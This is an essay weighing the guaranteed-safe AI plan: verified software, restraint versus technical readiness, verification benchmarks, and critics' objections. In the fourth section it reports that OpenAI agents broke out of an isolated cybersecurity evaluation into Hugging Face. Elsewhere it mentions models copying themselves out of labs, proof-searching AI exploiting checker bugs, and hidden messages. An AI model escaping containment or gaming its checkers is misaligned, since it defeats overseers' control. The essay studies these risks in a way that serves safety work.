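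Verified software may take longer to adopt than to prove correct. Volunteers maintain much of the internet's older software, and they read proposed changes at human speed. *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) discusses the worry that attackers will send them subtly harmful changes written with AI, forcing them to be more careful just when they need to be faster. The author usually answers that developers can prove the fixes correct, but concedes that "it's a hard social problem". A maintainer still has to check that the proof is about the right property. To encourage teams to get components into use, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else if a team has taken no steps towards deploying or selling its work within a year of finishing.

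How much partial coverage helps depends on how many systems an attacker must break into. Suppose that half of all critical systems are verified and impossible to break, and that an attacker can break all the others. If a disaster requires breaking into four particular systems, such as those of four separate power companies, the chance that all four are vulnerable is 6 per cent. If any one of the four would be enough, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 94 per cent. With 90 per cent coverage, these figures fall to 0.01 per cent and 34 per cent. Verified software could therefore make a nationwide blackout much less likely early in its adoption, but it would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one badly protected laboratory until coverage was nearly complete.

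### How resilience and restraint affect each other

A short delay helps more if defenders use it well. According to a leaked Anthropic draft quoted in *Monday AI Radar #19*, the company planned to give its Mythos model to cyber defenders first, so they could prepare for the attacks expected from later models. Open-weight models follow within months, so the head start is likely to be short. It is long enough to fix many known flaws and verify a few important components, but much too short to rebuild a country's infrastructure.

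Better defences can also make restraint easier to enforce. A cap on training does little if someone can steal the finished model, or if the model can copy itself out of the laboratory. ARIA's call therefore includes the software that runs AI models, where a proof might show that nobody can read a model's weights without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI had installed verified barriers around the evaluation, they might have contained the agents, provided that the agents relied on flaws in the software.

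But resilience may make developers less willing to hold back. In ARIA's two-player game, restraint was stable for up to 17.7 years if mainstream AI had a 50 per cent chance of ruining both players. If better defences reduced that chance to 20 per cent, restraint would be stable for only 5.3 years. Two players who trusted each other enough to wait ten years at the higher risk would race at the lower one, and their chance of disaster would rise from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent. If they were going to race anyway, the same defences would reduce it from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. ARIA did not make this calculation, but it supports the change of plan for anyone who has concluded that the players will race. Anyone who still expects an agreement has some reason to worry that defences could reassure governments without adequately protecting them.

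The new plan also relies on the AI systems that the old one wanted to hold back. ARIA dropped its own machine-learning work because it expected commercial models to find the proofs, and Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use its open-source tools to train their next models. This could make those models better at formal reasoning and more capable in general. A small program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it, but AI will also help to write the specifications, and people have to examine those themselves. An AI searching hard for proofs may also find a bug that makes the checker accept a false one, so ARIA has asked for teams to verify the checkers. The second thesis lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". If they do not, defenders could lose their main source of new proofs when they most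 need it.

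## Is restraint the plan's weakest link?

A plan's weakest link is the condition whose improvement would most raise the chance that the whole plan works. For guaranteed-safe AI, there are two main candidates. One is technical readiness, meaning that engineers build certified systems good enough to end the acute risk period. The other is restraint, meaning that nobody releases a catastrophic unverified system before then. If T is the probability of technical readiness, R is the probability that restraint lasts long enough, and the two are independent, the plan works with probability

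P = T × R.

Suppose T is 60 per cent and R is 20 per cent, so P is 12 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to R raises P to 18 per cent, while adding ten to T raises it to 14 per cent. If both conditions are equally easy to improve, it is better to improve the less likely one. They may not be equally easy, and a mathematician who cannot negotiate treaties may still do the most good by working on proofs.

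R also depends on how long restraint must last. If restraint has a chance b of breaking down each year, the chance that it lasts t years is (1 − b)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 77 per cent | 60 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent | 21 per cent |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate, and they assume that restraint has already begun, which it has not. But they show that T and R are not independent. With a 10 per cent yearly risk that restraint fails and a fifteen-year wait, halving the risk raises R from 21 to 46 per cent, and halving the wait raises it to 45. Faster technical work therefore helps restraint about as much as a proportionally more stable treaty.

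### The second system problem

Even if technical success were certain, P could not be higher than R. To illustrate this, the blogger dynomight imagines in *The second system problem* that one person carefully builds a completely harmless AI. Another person sees how good it is, builds one sloppily, and everyone dies. Dynomight argues that if AI is dangerous by default, somebody has to stop everyone, everywhere, from ever building an unsafe one. The obvious methods are regulation, secrecy, control of hardware and worldwide surveillance. These have little to do with the technical problem and may be harder than solving it.

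The guaranteed-safe plan needs restraint only until certified systems can protect people, so "forever" is too strong. But dynomight doubts that society could ever protect itself well enough. The essay borrows a thought experiment from Bostrom, in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. People could survive this by abandoning cities. If Americans were spread evenly over the continental United States, only about 1,200 of them would be within the area heavily damaged by the country's most powerful warhead. An AI is a worse problem because it can adapt. If people split into isolated groups to stop a virus, the AI could design one that birds carry.

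This argument is much better for biology than for software, where a proof about every possible input holds however clever the attacker is. But if even one important kind of attack has no defense, restraint has to continue indefinitely.

A critic of Ammann's 2025 defence of guaranteed-safe AI raised a similar complaint about AI that might manipulate people. Nobody knows how to specify that an AI will not manipulate people, the critic argued, so the proposal might amount to "don't build such AIs", in which case its supporters should say so directly. Or it might mean using such AIs only for tasks where a machine can check the answer, and the critic asked how much valuable work that would cover.

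Ammann's proposal includes a version of the second option. The AI would have to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information, too little for a hidden message. This might contain an AI whose owner agrees to use it this way, but the critic is right that the plan depends on less careful owners not building one.

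In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro comes close to conceding that restraint is the plan's weakest link. He says he has designs for a peaceful and prosperous end state, but they require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. He thinks the period before that infrastructure is in place is the most dangerous.

### Would enforceable restraint make certificates redundant?

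A world that could hold back unverified AI for fifteen years would be safe from it for those years, even without certificates. Certificates would make people richer but not much safer if governments could keep up the restraint, and would arrive too late if they could not. Either way, the argument goes, people who want to prevent a catastrophe should work on restraint.

Certificates are redundant only if governments can maintain a ban indefinitely, and that assumption is the weak point in this argument. A ban with a 5 per cent yearly chance of breaking down has a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty years and an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty. If certified systems make the ban unnecessary after ten years, it needs to last only that long, and its chance of doing so is 60 per cent. The yearly risk would probably also rise, because dangerous models keep getting cheaper to train. *What is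 it to solve the alignment problem* similarly distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, and notes that a plan to avoid it may not be sustainable.

Certified products could also make people more willing to accept restraint. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that AGI would currently add little value beyond what controllable tools can provide. ARIA is much less optimistic. In its game, certified systems provide 16.9 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI during a ten-year wait, and players hold back if they put the risk of racing at 34 per cent or more. If certified systems provided 80 per cent of the value, that threshold would fall to about 9 per cent.

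In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that safe tools can compete this well. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains a program-testing library that about a million developers use, but does not expect explicitly written software to beat machine learning at what machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds also calls tool AI unstable because a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues conceded about their Scientist AI.

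In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) offers a possible answer to the first objection. It builds on the earlier idea of having AI rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger fraction of what they know into code. If so, certified software might keep up with machine learning.

In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which an automated system extracted the addition algorithm a network had learned, wrote it in Python, and proved that it works for all numbers. He argues that results like this make it easier to defend a law banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds. Legislators are more likely to demand a guarantee if they have seen somebody produce one.

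In a later comment on Kolly and Segerie's post, one of the two says that the complete lack of prototypes is the main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. The commenter also considers international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected, but says this applies to every other plan too.

The problem of restraint applies to every plan short of a singleton, which is a good reason not to abandon guaranteed-safe AI for a rival with the same problem. But that doesn't make restraint any more likely, and some rivals need less of it than others. Amodei's plan, for example, needs only short delays because it relies on training and testing to make general AI safe.

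Partial restraint also helps, which the simple product P = T × R leaves out. In the earlier illustration with ten developers, the world had a 22 per cent chance of getting through fifteen years. If governments could hold back seven of the ten, the chance would rise to 64 per cent, so a treaty that doesn't stop everyone may still be very valuable.

Coordination may also be less hopeless than people suppose. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what exactly the difficulty is when four of the people who seem unable to escape the arms race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. This is a good question about company leaders, who could fairly easily meet and make a deal, but it gives less reassurance about governments, which would have to enforce the deal on companies whose leaders are not worried.

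### Can anyone write good enough models and specifications?

Other critics think the plan would fail even if every government cooperated. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the most important threats are in the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the total failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

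Living things are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson points to a 2022 simulation of one unusually simple cell, which contained two billion atoms and ran for only 20 minutes of simulated time. The human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to measure a body in detail before simulating it, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against most or all of the worst AI threats are not coming soon.

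Ammann answers that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the soft rubber on the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified limit on its error, so although the robot is good evidence that rough models can be useful, it is much weaker evidence that they can support a guarantee.

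A comment on Dickson's essay also says it attacks a straw man, because nobody needs to simulate a whole body to stop a DNA synthesiser from making smallpox. The machine can reject sequences on a list. A list of known pathogens would miss a new one, so Omohundro prefers one of permitted sequences, chosen by a biosafety board. A list of permitted sequences is a much easier specification to write, but scientists would have to wait for the board's approval before making anything new.

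Proving what a system will do is generally easier than proving that it will cause no harm. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter imagines a program that controls two motors. Its programmer can prove that the motors will never run in opposite directions. But suppose the program also uses the internet, and some ordinary-looking sequence of its messages triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the programmer would have to describe every way the rest of the world might break, and even a complete model of the program wouldn't help with that.

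This objection seriously undermines a plan to certify a general AI that can act anywhere, but it matters much less for a grid controller that can only adjust voltages. The same is true of an objection to Dalrymple's 2022 plan, whose world model was supposed to cover everything relevant to preventing a catastrophe. A commenter who had worked on quantum chemistry for years replied to Kolly and Segerie that simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Domain-by-domain deployment avoids most of this problem by starting in fields where engineers already have good models.

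Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and that it might be better to study the possible threats directly. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where other people can check them. That is a real advantage, though the assumptions could still be false.

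Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann disagree less about neural networks than they seem to. Hatfield-Dodds calls even small language models far too large to verify, and Ammann largely agrees, because the plan does not depend on verifying them.

Even a valid proof may not apply to the machine a buyer receives. Dickson asks how the buyer could know that this machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors. Ammann suggests cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, but the most ambitious hardware of this kind does not yet have a prototype. Until that hardware exists, certificates for physical systems will need inspectors, just as restraint does.

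Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that there are fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour. Young finds that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to verify an arbitrary AI. But engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, and NP-complete problems often have many easy cases.

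### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

Until recently, writing the proofs was also a major obstacle. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each and prove it correct. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust) leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs the steps spelled out. On an easier Dafny test, where only the proof was missing, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Tegmark, who worked on the benchmark, used these figures to argue that verified software would soon be practical.

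Harder tests then produced lower scores. In February, *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported top scores of 40.3 per cent in Dafny and 7.8 per cent in Lean on 77 classical algorithms. In May, the best model on another benchmark, VeriContest, proved only 13.95 per cent of its Rust programs correct on the first attempt.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's 1,007 problems into 1,325 theorems in Lean. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them, taking about 35 hours and costing $1,792 in total. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

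The comparison with May is not quite fair, because the earlier models had one attempt in Verus and Opus could submit each proof up to 40 times. But 71 per cent of Opus's proofs passed at the first official check. When Serbanuta and colleagues used the benchmark's own Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus failed on only one. The recorded cost of a second full run, which tried a cheaper model first, was only $643.

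Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected major help with the approach as a whole only from superintelligence. Omohundro passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. On proofs, Omohundro has turned out to be closer to right. The evidence still comes from short competition programs, and verifying an operating system is a much bigger job, but the effort that proofs require is no longer a good reason to dismiss the plan.

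However, all 1,007 problems came with a specification that experts had reviewed. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without one. They took 500 real bug reports, written in ordinary language, and wrote a formal specification of what each repair should achieve. For a chart that cut off part of its data, the specification required the chart's edges to enclose every data point and touch the outermost ones.

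Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 85 to 95 per cent when it received a correct specification, but it did no better with a specification it had to write itself than with none. Only 56 per cent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of what the program should do, so a program could satisfy them and still be wrong.

A newer model might do better, but Ma and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language. Experts make such mistakes too. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy, partly because people had left them incomplete.

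Other research in 2026 reached similar conclusions. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the absence of specifications a key bottleneck. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote a large collection of verified security software, but finding errors that the proofs had missed still required ordinary tests and human review. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but does not, by itself, reduce the work needed to trust them.

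None of these tests measured whether AI can write a sound model of a power grid or a virus. Proofs that are easier to produce also don't stop a developer who does not want a certificate. They may shorten the wait for certified systems, which would help restraint, but these proofs come from the same general models whose rapid progress led ARIA to change course. If dangerous systems also arrive sooner by the same number of years, the shorter wait does not help the plan.

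### The weak point of a guardian AI

The weakest link in the older singleton plan is instead the technical problem of building an AI that is both safe and able to restrain rivals. Restraint would follow from solving that problem, but many ways of making an AI safe also make it a poor guardian. In dynomight's examples, a guardian with limited abilities would lose to an AI without such limits, one that only answers questions could not act against a rival, and one confined to a box could not stop another AI from stealing nuclear launch codes.

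Even if the guardian controlled every weapon and could release protective viruses, it might lose to a rival that was faster because it was less careful. To avoid that, the guardian would have to stop people from building rivals, have an unbeatable head start, or be a kind of system that safety did not weaken.

Multiplying the probabilities gives a rough comparison. If T is 80 per cent and restraint has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in each of fifteen years, the guaranteed-safe plan has about a 16 per cent chance of working. By that measure, a singleton project with a 20 per cent chance of success would be better. But failure is much worse under the singleton plan, since a guardian with the wrong goals could cause the catastrophe itself. People may therefore agree on both probabilities but prefer different plans because some fear a powerful AI going wrong more than others do.

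### What the critics disagree about

Much of the disagreement between Ammann and the technical critics comes from judging different versions of the plan. Dickson judges it as protection from the most serious AI threats, while Ammann judges it as a method for well-understood fields, so both could easily be right.

For a power grid, restraint is the weaker link. Technical readiness is fairly likely because engineers have good equations and can specify what they want, and AI can increasingly find the proofs. For an AI that talks to people and may manipulate them, the technical link is weaker, because nobody can write the specification and restraint would not produce one. But if people are content never to build such an AI, everything depends on restraint.
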